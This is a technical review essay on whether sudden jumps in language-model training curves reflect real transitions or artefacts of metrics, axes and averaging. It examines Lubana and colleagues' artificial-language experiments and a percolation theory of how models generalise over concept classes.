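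The model could score 33% without any generalisation if it took its descriptor from memory 26% of the time and otherwise picked one at random. The remembered descriptors would all be valid, and so would a tenth of the random ones, which gives 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.74 ≈ 0.33.

Experiments with another kind of model show that this is a practical problem. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) describes diffusion models trained on different numbers of strings from an artificial grammar. These models generate a string by gradually removing noise from it. With fewer than 4,096 training strings, they began generating valid strings only when they started copying the training set. With larger sets, they generated new valid strings before they started copying. Checking only whether the strings were valid would have counted both as successes. In online learning, the corresponding risk is repeated pairs of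 words, not repeated sentences.

If the test supplies both the entity and the descriptor, drawing evenly on all valid pairs, the average probability of the missing descriptor can't distinguish memorising pairs from learning the whole class. A perfect memoriser divides its probability among the 270 descriptors linked to the entity. It gives 1/270 to 15% of the valid descriptors and nothing to the rest, so its average is 0.15 × 1/270 = 1/1,800. A model that has learned the whole class gives 1/1,800 to every valid descriptor, so it has the same average. The score measures the total probability given to the right class, regardless of how the model divides it among the descriptors.

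Comparing the loss on linked pairs with the loss on all valid pairs works better, because the logarithm makes the loss large when a model gives some valid words almost no probability. The memoriser that scores 33% in free generation would have a loss on the descriptor of about 6.9 for a linked pair and 10.1 for an unseen one. A model that reached the same score by learning classes would have a loss of about 8.6 on both.

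Lubana and colleagues found that sentences with linked pairs were very slightly more probable than sentences with any valid pair. This favours generalisation, but they scored whole sentences, which could hide memorisation. Since 15% of valid pairs are linked, the memoriser's loss on the descriptor would differ by about 2.7 between the two groups. Averaged over a ten-token sentence, the difference would be under 0.3, which could also look slight on a plot. Measuring the loss on the descriptor alone would settle whether the model had generalised or memorised.

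Lubana and colleagues also test whether a valid descriptor is among the model's 1,800 most probable choices, which is the number of properties in a class. A model that had learned the classes perfectly would score 100%. A perfect memoriser would rank its 270 remembered descriptors first, fill the other 1,530 places more or less at random, and score about 22%. Any result well above that would be difficult to explain by memory. They use this score mainly to measure how the transition point moves when the number of properties changes.

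Even if the model generalises by the end, it need not have memorised first. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found that generalisation came before memorisation. They used a language with six categories of ten words. Words from five of the categories always appear in the same order, and a word from the sixth comes either before or after them, so the language has 2 × 10⁶ equally likely strings. A model that knew the rules perfectly but remembered no particular string would need log₂(2 × 10⁶) ≈ 20.9 bits to encode each one. A model that needs fewer bits for its training strings must have memorised something about them.

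Wang and two colleagues trained transformers of three sizes on half of the possible five-word combinations and tested them on others. Early in training, the number of bits fell towards 20.9 for familiar and unfamiliar strings together. Later, the two larger models fell below 20.9 on familiar strings while getting worse on unfamiliar ones. The smallest model stayed close to 20.9 on both.

Their models went through the same million strings about 128 times, which encourages memorisation late in training. The test was also easier in one respect, because practically every pair of neighbouring words in the unfamiliar strings had already appeared in the training set. Those strings were new combinations of five words, but the training set contained 50,000 combinations. Lubana and colleagues' model, by contrast, has to accept an entity and a descriptor that it has never seen together. The results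 therefore don't rule out an early period of memorisation in that model, but they show that a small transformer can generalise without memorising first. The low descriptive score before step 10,000 could also mean that Lubana and colleagues' model has learned very little about most descriptors, whether by memory or by rule.

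## Could the metric, the axis or the averaging create the jumps?

A curve can bend sharply because the model changed suddenly or because of how researchers scored and plotted its progress. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric explains many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected. Those curves compare models of different sizes, but the same argument applies to one model trained on increasing amounts of data.

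### How a strict score sharpens steady progress

Suppose a model has to give a ten-token answer and gets each token right with probability p. If its errors are independent, its exact match score is p¹⁰:

| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy p from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, raises exact match on a ten-token answer more than fivefold. For an answer of L tokens, exact match rises L·pᴸ⁻¹ times as fast as per-token accuracy, which approaches L times as fast only when p is close to 1. Schaeffer and two colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. The effect is milder if errors cluster in the same answers.

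Small test sets make the rise look more abrupt. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, the model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it would then score exactly zero about nine times in ten and seem to have no ability.

Multiple-choice scores change more abruptly, because a question counts as correct only if the right option has the highest probability. With two options, raising the right one's probability from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the question's score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.27 to 0.23. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is an underlying continuous score and τ is the threshold for success. A gradual rise in Z produces a sudden jump in A only if most questions cross the threshold at about the same time.

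Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even on accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

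Schaeffer and colleagues could also create apparent jumps by changing the metric. Small networks they trained to reconstruct images improved smoothly in squared error, but seemed to jump when they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off.

They conclude only that some of the emergent abilities claimed so far look like mirages, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. They explicitly allow that large language models may have emergent abilities. Later accounts can make the argument sound stronger. *Agentic Large Language Models*, for example, presents the underlying measures as following a smooth, predictable power law across scales.

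In the artificial language, this argument applies most strongly to the grammaticality score. Sentences average ten tokens, and one misplaced token usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. If errors were independent, grammaticality could rise from 5% to 90% while the share of acceptable tokens rose only from 74% to 99%. The relative type check depends on fewer choices. If three have to be right, a rise from 5% to 95% requires the success rate on each to go from 37% to 98%, so the change would be large even when measured per choice.

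Exact match also doesn't explain why the model learned to unscramble the longer relative sentences well before the shorter descriptive ones. If all tokens were equally difficult, it would learn short sentences first. At a per-token accuracy of 0.9, the exact-match score would be 0.53 for six tokens and 0.43 for eight. The descriptive sentences probably came later because descriptors are rare. If the model always gets the other words right, exact match equals its accuracy on the descriptor, so the strict score doesn't make the jump any sharper.

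### Three replies

Lubana and colleagues respond to the argument in an appendix to the conference paper, mainly by arguing that jumps also appear in continuous measures. They cite an experiment by Pulkit Gopalani and colleagues in which a network's mean squared error fell suddenly, and they point to the falls in their own model's loss.

This reply is persuasive for the change at about step 1,000, when the loss fell on all three tasks. It is weaker for the descriptive type constraints, where the fall is barely visible. The loss is also not a neutral measure, because it is logarithmic. It falls by 0.69 whenever the probability of the correct token doubles, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1.

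Later work mostly supports the reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites four studies as evidence of sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the losses on individual examples or inside the network during single training runs. In one of these studies, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear once the training loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the score is continuous.

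*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This makes a scoring artefact less likely, but the measures are not independent, because a change in vocabulary also changes word length.

The mathematical example from 2023 assumes that the loss on each token follows a power law, and Lubana and colleagues also object to this. Under a power law, the loss falls by the same proportion every time the scale doubles. Average losses often behave like this, but the loss on a single token need not. The objection is fair about the example, but it doesn't refute the argument, because Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they used the power law only as an illustration, and exact match will sharpen any gradual rise in per-token accuracy.

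The argument holds only if the rise is gradual. The loss curves for separate tasks are evidence against a gradual rise at step 1,000, although each curve still averages over many tokens.

Lubana and colleagues cite a follow-up by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, as showing that individual tokens can make discontinuous progress, but it doesn't really show this. The follow-up examines how closely a model's score on each multiple-choice question tracks the amount of computation used in training. For about 90% of questions on the ARC Challenge benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with computation above 0.75. The main analysis uses rank correlation, which is perfect for any curve that always rises, so a high value is consistent with either gradual progress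 or a jump.

The follow-up weakens the earlier advice to switch to a continuous score. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, only about 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. The wrong options caused the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three have 0.2 each, it answers correctly, but if one of them has 0.6, it answers wrongly. Predicting the score therefore requires knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes, and this is also true of a continuous score that includes those options.

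The remaining reply is that a score has to measure progress on the task. Lubana and colleagues use the sum 10 + 11 = 21 as an example. Token edit distance treats the wrong answers 22 and 11 as equally bad, although 22 is much closer to 21. The paper prints the distance as (|x − 2| + |y − 1|)/2, where x and y are the two digits of the answer. This formula gives 0.5 for both answers, but the paper reports 1. A value of 1 fits the definition used by Schaeffer and colleagues, since each answer needs one replacement.

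The example shows that a poor score can produce a smooth curve, but not that the jump under exact match is real, because exact match also gives 22 and 11 the same score, zero. Numerical error, which is also continuous, would separate them, since they are off by 1 and 10 respectively. It is also debatable which answer shows more progress, since a model that writes 11 has got the last digit right.

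The ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides about the 2023 paper, raises the related concern that many abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probabilities. For example, a program that is almost right may still be useless. The strict score may therefore be the right one for judging when a model becomes useful, even if it reveals little about how the model learned.

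Lubana and colleagues checked their results with per-token accuracy, which they consider a poor measure of unscrambling because it ignores sentence structure. The early jump was easy to see, but the later one, which they link to the descriptive constraints, was visible only in an enlarged plot.

### What a logarithmic axis does

Even with a continuous score, the horizontal axis can make gradual change look like a jump. Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 100 to 1,000 is the same as the distance from 10,000 to 100,000. The table shows two quantities that change smoothly. The score rises by half a percentage point every 1,000 steps. The gap, such as the difference between the current loss and its final value, shrinks by the same proportion at every step, following e^(−t/1,000), where t is the number of steps.

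| Training steps (t) | Score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 50% | practically 0% |

On a logarithmic axis, these rows are equally far apart. The score seems to barely change for three-quarters of the plot and then rise sharply, and the gap seems to hold steady and then shrink suddenly at around step 1,000. On a linear axis, the score is a straight line and the gap closes fastest at the start. A fall in a continuous loss that looks sudden may therefore be steady decay.

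The choice of axis matters most for the descriptive type constraints. Lubana and colleagues give approximate scores of 11% at step 1,000, 15% at step 10,000 and 33% at step 100,000. The first tenfold increase in data adds 4 percentage points and the next adds 18, which looks like a sudden rise on a logarithmic axis. But the average gain per 1,000 steps falls from about 0.44 points to 0.20.

Averages over such long stretches could hide a flat period followed by a real bend, but the case for a sudden change of slope is incomplete without a plot on a linear axis. Steady linear growth doesn't fit the reported curve either. A straight line from 15% to 33% would gain 10 points between steps 50,000 and 100,000, while the logarithmic growth that Lubana and colleagues describe would gain about five.

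A linear axis can mislead in the other direction. It squeezes the first 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run into the first hundredth of the plot, so any early change looks instantaneous. Enlarging that part of the plot fixes this. The jump in the relative type constraints should remain visible when enlarged, because the score stays low for hundreds of steps after the first grammatical sentences appear and only then rises.

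Cho proposes a stricter standard: a jump has to survive many reasonable transformations of both axes. For example, one could replace the number of updates with the overall size of the model's parameters, or take the logarithm of the score several times. The standard depends heavily on which transformations count as reasonable. Any curve that always rises becomes a straight line if one stretches the horizontal axis in the right way, so no jump would survive every possible transformation.

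Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, applied this kind of check to BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words. They replaced training steps on the horizontal axis with three other measures: the size of the parameters, the parameters' distance from their starting point, and the approximate length of the path the parameters had taken. The jumps remained on all three axes, and also when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous scores.

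### Averaging over tasks and runs

Averaging usually hides jumps instead of creating them. At any step, the slope of an average lies between the smallest and largest slopes of the curves being averaged. If ten tasks jump from 0 to 100% one at a time, 1,000 steps apart, their average rises ten points every 1,000 steps and looks almost steady.

Lubana and colleagues think averaging across tasks is probably why their total loss falls more smoothly than the losses on separate tasks. Unscrambling makes up a tenth of the examples, so if all examples were equally long, a sudden fall of 1.0 in the unscrambling loss would lower the total by only 0.1. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in an altered version of BERT. Its ability to use contexts of different lengths jumped at different times, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

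An average score can jump because the mix of sentences being averaged changes during training. If a model is scored on sentences it generates freely, and it suddenly starts writing more of the kind it is already good at, the average will jump even if the model's ability on each kind stays the same. Testing the model on a fixed set of sentences avoids this.

Averaging over runs can make sudden jumps look gradual if the runs jump at different steps. Suppose three runs jump from 0 to 100% at steps 900, 1,000 and 1,200. Their average rises in three stages over 300 steps, and the average of a hundred such runs would look like a smooth slope. An average of 50% can mean that every run scores 50%, or that half score zero and half score 100%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes both results that split into two groups by seed and gradual curves for the population as a whole.

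The transition came at similar points in Lubana and colleagues' three runs, each with a different seed, so averaging probably did not distort their curves much. But three runs are too few to show how often the transition comes much earlier or later.

### Locating the transition point

People can disagree about where a curve begins to rise, so Chen and colleagues use a formula:

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

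Here f is the score and Δ is the width of the window. The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps. The formula picks the step where the gain increases most. In this invented example, there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps:

| Step | Score (%) | Change in gain, Δ = 1,000 | Change in gain, Δ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | – | – |
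| 2,000 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 3,000 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 12 | 6 | **36** |
| 5,000 | 20 | **22** | 30 |
| 6,000 | 50 | −20 | −26 |
| 7,000 | 60 | −8 | −37 |
| 8,000 | 62 | −1 | – |
| 9,000 | 63 | – | – |

With the narrow window, the difference at step 5,000 is 22 points, a gain of 30 minus the previous gain of 8. No other step has a larger difference, so the transition point is 5,000. With the wider window, the transition point moves to 4,000, because the comparison at that step includes the steep rise between 5,000 and 6,000.

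Checkpoint spacing has a similar effect. For the same training run, a window of 2,000 would put the transition at 5,000 if the researchers had saved checkpoints only at odd-numbered thousands, and at 4,000 if they had saved them only at even-numbered thousands.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make separate jumps look simultaneous. If one score jumps at step 3,200 and another at step 4,800, checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 5,000 will show both jumps in the same interval. This is a problem for any definition of emergence that requires several tasks to improve together. Chen and colleagues warn that sparse checkpoints may explain why some jumps in their standard model seem to coincide. The public checkpoints they examined from other BERT runs were too far apart to show when the jumps happened.

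The formula returns an answer for every curve, including one with no jump, so the size of the change in gain matters as much as its position. A score of about 50% on 1,000 test strings has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The formula combines three such scores and counts the middle one twice, so its result has a standard error of about 3.9 points if each checkpoint has its own random test strings. In the example, noise could easily produce a change of 2 or 6 points, but not one of 22. A wider window makes a real bend easier to distinguish from noise but locates it less precisely.

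For a falling loss, the formula gives the point where the drop levels off, so finding where the drop begins requires reversing the sign. On a logarithmic axis, the formula must compare gains over equal ratios, such as from 1,000 to 10,000 steps and from 10,000 to 100,000. Steady growth then has its largest change in gain at the last step that can be tested, however long the run. If the transition point moves later whenever training is extended, it may therefore reflect steady growth rather than a jump.

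Lubana and colleagues locate the jump differently in the task of unscrambling descriptive sentences. They fit two connected straight lines to the score on a logarithmic axis, one for the plateau and one for the rise, and take the point where the lines meet. This uses the whole curve, so it depends less on any single checkpoint. But the fit assumes a bend, and would also place one in steady linear growth plotted on the same axis.

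### Checking a reported jump

A reported jump is more credible if the researchers have done the following:

- **Compared strict and continuous scores.** For exact match, they can raise per-token accuracy to the power of the answer's length. If the result reproduces the jump, the strict score is a sufficient explanation.
- **Used both a linear and a logarithmic axis**, and enlarged the part of the linear plot around the jump.
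- **Shown separate curves for each run and each task**, using test sentences that stay the same throughout training.
- **Saved frequent checkpoints around the jump** and reported how far the transition point moves with different windows.
- **Used enough test questions** to measure low scores and to distinguish a bend from sampling noise.
- **Varied the test.** *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends separating questions by difficulty, changing the prompts and removing worked examples from them. It also recommends looking inside the model for measures of progress that move before the visible jump.

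Researchers should also choose the task and the score before they look at the curves. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores per task and results for about ten model families. That gives roughly 88,000 combinations, and some would show a jump by chance. Researchers could guard against this by fixing the score and the expected transition point before a second training run.

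## How can a model accept word pairs it has never seen together?

In the artificial language, about 1.38 million valid pairs of an entity and a property never occur in the training text. To accept such a pair, a model has to infer from other pairs that the two words belong together. *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*, a workshop paper by Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), first suggested percolation as an explanation. As a model sees more text, it connects more words into a network, and it can generalise once enough of them are connected. The workshop paper called this a qualitative theory. The later conference paper calculates how many pairs the model has to see before it can generalise.

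### Chains of shared words

Lubana and colleagues draw a link between an entity and a property once the model has seen them together in a sentence. Suppose it has read that men walk, that men are stoic, that lawyers walk and that telephones ring. It has never read about a stoic lawyer. But lawyers walk, men also walk, and men can be stoic, so the chain Lawyer–Walk–Man–Stoic suggests that "stoic lawyer" is valid. No chain leads from Lawyer to Ring. (Walk and Ring would be verbs in the artificial language, although the theory is about descriptions.)

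The same reasoning works as matrix arithmetic. The concept density matrix, D, has a row for each entity and a column for each property. Its entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, to show how much text supports a pair, but here 1 simply means "seen" and 0 "not seen":

| D | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying D by its transpose Dᵀ, which is D with rows and columns swapped, compares the entities with each other. Each entry of DDᵀ is the number of properties that two entities share:

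| DDᵀ | Man | Lawyer | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying by D again passes properties between entities that have something in common. For Lawyer and Stoic, we take the Lawyer row of DDᵀ and the Stoic column of D, which gives 1×1 + 1×0 + 0×0 = 1. For Lawyer and Ring, the sum is 1×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 0. The full result is:

| DDᵀD | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
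|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 2 | **1** | **0** |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry counts the routes of exactly three links between two words, including routes that double back on themselves. Lubana and colleagues define the concept propagation matrix of order n as

T⁽ⁿ⁾ = (DDᵀ)ⁿD,

which counts routes of 2n + 1 links. Raising n brings in pairs that only longer chains connect. Lawyer–Ring stays at zero however large n becomes, because the telephone shares no property with either person. When the pairs with positive entries fill out a whole class and the others stay at zero, the matrix has recovered the class.

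The matrix describes what the seen pairs imply, but doesn't show how a transformer would work it out. A transformer doesn't store D or multiply it by anything. One plausible explanation is that training gives similar lists of numbers to words that appear alongside similar words, so some of what the model learns about Man carries over to Lawyer.

### When a random network joins up

In bond percolation, we start with a network of possible links and keep each one independently with probability p. If p is small, the nodes form many small clusters. Above a value called the percolation threshold, one cluster contains a sizeable share of all the nodes. Newman, Strogatz and Watts, in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, worked out the mathematics for many kinds of network, including two-sided ones. Their two-sided example links each film to the actors in its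 cast. Entities and properties also form a two-sided network.

We can find the threshold by counting. Let |E| be the number of entities and |K| the number of properties. Start at an entity and follow one of its links to a property:

1. The property has a link to each of the other |E| − 1 entities with probability p, so the next hop leads to p(|E| − 1) new entities on average.
2. Each of those entities leads to p(|K| − 1) new properties on average.
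3. Two hops therefore multiply the number of newly reached properties by p²(|E| − 1)(|K| − 1).

If this factor is below 1, the search soon runs out of new nodes. If it is above 1, the search can keep growing until it has covered a sizeable part of the network. The threshold p_c is the value at which the factor equals 1:

p_c = 1/√((|E| − 1)(|K| − 1)) ≈ 1/√(|E||K|).

Since there are |E||K| possible links, the network has about √(|E||K|) links at the threshold.

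This count assumes that each hop leads to a node the search hasn't already visited. In a large network that is nearly always true at first, because the chance of a closed loop in a small cluster shrinks in proportion to one over the number of nodes, as Newman and colleagues show. Blasiak and Durrett (2018), in *Random Oxford Graphs*, give the same condition for a two-sided network. For a closely related network in which every node has at least one link, they also prove that clusters below the threshold are small, with the largest growing only with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

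One concept class in the standard language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is √162,000 ≈ 402 pairs, or about one in 400. At the threshold, an entity has about 4.5 links on average and a property has 0.22, and their product is roughly 1, as expected. About 80% of the properties have no links because the model hasn't yet seen them in a sentence.

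The total for all ten classes is about 4,025 pairs. Lubana and colleagues apply the formula to the whole language and get the same number, √(900 × 18,000) ≈ 4,025, even though no link joins two classes. The totals match because splitting the language into ten equal classes divides the threshold for each class by ten, and adding up the ten thresholds gives the original number.

*From Approximation to Emergence* holds that a toy model should predict a curve, not just offer an analogy. The threshold partly meets this standard because it predicts how the amount of data needed should change with the number of words. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the percolation model more loosely, with "local grammar regularities or concepts" as the nodes. That version would be hard to test, since nobody knows how to count the regularities in a natural language, whereas words are easy to count.

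### If some words have more links than others

The simple formula starts from a network in which every entity could link to every property. For other starting networks, Lubana and colleagues use a general formula based on the method of Newman and colleagues:

p_c = √( ⟨k⟩₁⟨k⟩₂ / (⟨k(k−1)⟩₁⟨k(k−1)⟩₂) ).

Here k is the number of possible links at a node, the angle brackets mean an average, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for entities and properties. A search that follows a random link is ten times as likely to reach a node with ten links as a node with one, and it can then leave by any of the other nine links. The average number of ways onward is therefore ⟨k(k−1)⟩/⟨k⟩, which is larger than the ordinary average would suggest if a few nodes have many links.

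The standard language needs this formula because its training text uses only 15% of the valid pairs. Each entity has 270 possible links, so a path that arrives by one of them has 269 ways onward. Each property has 13.5 links on average, which gives about 13.35 ways onward if the links are random. The threshold is then p_c = 1/√(269 × 13.35) ≈ 1/60. One sixtieth of the 24,300 links in a class is about 405, practically the same as before, so withholding 85% of the pairs barely changes how many the model has to see before the class starts to join up.

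Very common words would make a bigger difference. If a tenth of the properties could apply to all 90 entities and the rest to only five each, the average would still be 13.5, but there would be about 61 ways onward from a property instead of 13. The threshold would fall to about 190 pairs. In real text, a few words are extremely common and most are rare, so a calculation that uses only the number of words could misplace the threshold.

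### Why the theory predicts a bend

Just above the threshold, two hops lead to slightly more than one new property on average, but most searches still stop by chance because a property often has no second link to follow. Only the few searches that keep going started inside the large cluster, so the cluster is tiny at first. Lubana and colleagues show that its size then grows in proportion to p − p_c. On a plot, the line is flat up to the threshold and then slopes upwards, with no vertical step.

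Two equations give the size of the cluster in a large network. Let a be the average number of links per entity, b the average per property, and s_E and s_K the shares of entities and properties in the large cluster. An entity is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it, which has probability e^(−a·s_K). The same argument applies to properties, so

s_E = 1 − e^(−a·s_K) and s_K = 1 − e^(−b·s_E).

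Solving these for one concept class gives:

| Pairs seen in the class | Multiple of the threshold | Entities in the cluster | Properties in the cluster | Valid pairs inside the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 443 | 1.1 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 503 | 1.25 | 55% | 14% | 8% |
| 604 | 1.5 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 805 | 2 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 1,610 | 4 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| 3,220 | 8 | 100% | 83% | 83% |

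The last column matters most for the type check, and it rises even more gently than the cluster itself. It shows the share of pairs in which the entity and the property are both in the large cluster, which they must be for a chain to connect them through it. This share is the product of the two previous columns, so near the threshold it grows with the square of p − p_c. If a model accepted exactly these pairs, its score would barely improve at the threshold and would not bend sharply there.

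After that, growth is close to logarithmic. Doubling the number of pairs from 805 to 1,610 adds 26 percentage points, and doubling it again adds 24. Lubana and colleagues also expect the cluster to grow roughly log-linearly, as the descriptive score does, though the real score rises far more slowly.

They also propose that the transformer moves from isolated pairs to a complete representation of the concept classes at the threshold, but the representation is not yet complete at that point. The last properties join the cluster only when the model has seen every property at least once, which takes about 13,500 pairs per class with random links, more than 30 times the threshold.

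The threshold is less sharp in a small network. Blasiak and Durrett illustrate this by linking a chromosome in one species to a chromosome in another if they contain related stretches of DNA. The factor for two hops is 1.7 between humans and elephants, well above the threshold, and the largest cluster contains 32 of the 49 chromosomes. Between humans and colobine monkeys, the factor is 0.3 and the largest cluster has six chromosomes. But Blasiak and Durrett admit that a giant cluster is hard to recognise among so few nodes. A concept class has 1,890 nodes, only 90 of which are entities, so chance would still make some classes connect earlier than others. Averaging over ten classes would smooth the bend further.

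### How many sightings does a link need?

To predict when the transition occurs in training, we must convert pairs into training steps. Lubana and colleagues assume that the number of steps is proportional to the number of pairs, so the transition point should also grow with √(|E||K|). This is reasonable if the model learns a pair from a single sentence, because repeated pairs are rare early in training. If a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, as they assume elsewhere, each step contains about 32 entity-descriptor pairs, and training would reach 4,025 pairs after about 126 steps.

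However, their estimate of what a memorising model could score assumes that the model needs to see a pair four times, so a link should count only after its fourth appearance. By the same arithmetic, 4,025 pairs have appeared four times by about step 7,300, which is much closer to the observed bend at around step 10,000. But the threshold then no longer grows with the square root of the number of properties. Doubling that number would delay the threshold to about step 13,100, an increase of 80%, while the square-root rule predicts 41%.

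### How long a chain can the model follow?

Percolation counts two words as connected no matter how many links lie between them. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the match between the theory and the model's inferences is exact only for infinitely many steps. For chains of up to 2n + 1 links, they estimate that an entity reaches about

⟨k⟩₁ⁿ⁺¹⟨k⟩₂ⁿ

properties, where the averages now refer to links the model has seen. (They multiply this by |E| and call the result a fraction, but it is a number of pairs. It has to be divided by |E||K| to give a fraction.)

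At the threshold, ⟨k⟩₁⟨k⟩₂ is about 1, so the estimate is 4.5 properties for every n. Following chains of three links instead of one would add only about 4.5 of the 1,800 properties in the class. The large cluster just above the threshold depends on very long chains, which a two-block model seems unlikely to benefit from unless many training steps can gradually achieve what a single pass through the network can't.

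Suppose the model can use chains of three links but no longer. The average number of such chains between an entity and a property is about p³|E||K|, since there are |E||K| possible routes and each needs three links. This number reaches 1 when the model has seen (|E||K|)^(2/3) pairs, or about 3,000 in one class, which is more than seven times the percolation threshold. The number of chains rises smoothly with p, so the network does not suddenly become useful at any particular point.

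The power of two-thirds makes the theory testable. If the number of properties doubles, a model limited to chains of three links needs 59% more pairs, one limited to five links needs 52% more, and one with no limit needs 41% more. Measurements precise enough to tell these apart could show how many links the model can chain together, provided that it can learn a link from a single example.

### Could the verbs reveal the classes first?

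A concept class covers verbs as well as descriptors. If the verbs in the training text follow the same classes, the model can also use them to learn which entities belong together. It learns to match verbs with subjects and objects early, so it may have sorted many of the entities into classes long before it knows much about descriptors.

A model like this wouldn't need long chains of descriptors. After seeing a new descriptor with one lawyer, it could accept it for every other human. The number of descriptors it hadn't yet seen would limit it, so the data needed would grow in direct proportion to |K| instead of its square root.

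Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* that tests of how language models combine familiar parts often allow several sources of generalisation at once. Success on unseen pairs is evidence that a model has generalised, but doesn't show which information in the text it used. Giving verbs and descriptors unrelated classes would remove this particular alternative.

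### What if the classes share words?

Chains reliably show which pairs are allowed in the artificial language only because its classes don't overlap. Suppose we add the property Old to the earlier example, and the model reads about an old lawyer and an old telephone, so that Lawyer and Telephone now share a property. In the new DDᵀD, the entry for Lawyer–Ring rises from 0 to 1, the same value as Lawyer–Stoic. A model that accepted every connected pair would then accept Lawyer–Ring as readily as Lawyer–Stoic.

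In a larger network, very few shared words would be enough to cause this. Once each of the ten classes has its own large cluster, nine links in the right places join them all into one. English has many such words, such as "old", "light" and "cold", which apply to people, buildings and ideas. If percolation were the only mechanism, a model trained on English would end up accepting almost any combination.

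The number of chains could still separate the classes. The word "lawyer" might have hundreds of chains leading to "stoic" and only a handful leading to "ringing". Percolation depends only on whether a chain exists. Methods for community detection, the problem of finding hidden groups from the links in a network, can use the number of chains. In the standard version of the problem, the stochastic block model, links are more common within groups than between them. If there are too few links, no method can find the groups better than guessing.

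Lubana and colleagues draw on this problem in a passage of their preprint that the conference version leaves out. They cite a 2016 result by Laura Florescu and Will Perkins that, in two-sided networks, the density needed to detect the groups scales as 1/√(|E||K|), just as the percolation threshold does. They conclude that the model should begin to tell the classes apart at about the point where it begins to generalise within them.

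The detection and percolation thresholds scale in the same way, but they can differ by a constant factor. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and (1 + s)/2 is the share of links that stay within a group. Each link in a chain multiplies the strength of the evidence about the group by s, and the detection threshold is 1/s² times the percolation threshold. If all links stay within their group, s is 1 and the thresholds are equal. If 90% do, the model needs about 1.6 times as many pairs, and if 75% do, it needs four times as many.

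This is a better argument for the square root than percolation on its own, because it still holds when the classes overlap somewhat. But the detection threshold is the point where some method could beat guessing, and training a transformer by small steps may not be one of those methods. A model could pass the threshold and still need far more text before it made any use of the groups.

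## Does the percolation model predict when the jump comes?

According to the percolation model, the number of training steps before the transition should grow with √(|E||K|), where |E| is the number of entities and |K| is the number of properties. Quadrupling the number of properties with the entities fixed should double that number. Lubana and colleagues tested this by training models on languages with different numbers of properties.

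### Adding more properties

Their sweep from 14,800 to 38,800 properties covers 16 languages. These languages differ only in the number of descriptive properties and share the same grammar and 200 verbs. The versions with 1,800 entities and with two concept classes each had their own full sweep.

The model learned the grammar at about the same step in every language, and the timing of the relative type constraints didn't change either. This is a useful control, because the extra properties give the model for the largest language about three million more parameters than the model for the smallest. If a larger vocabulary slowed training overall, the model would have learned the grammar later too.

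The model did learn the descriptive type constraints later as the number of properties grew, and its scores were lower. The delay is clearest when the model unscrambles descriptive sentences. The curves otherwise kept the same shape, with a plateau followed by a climb.

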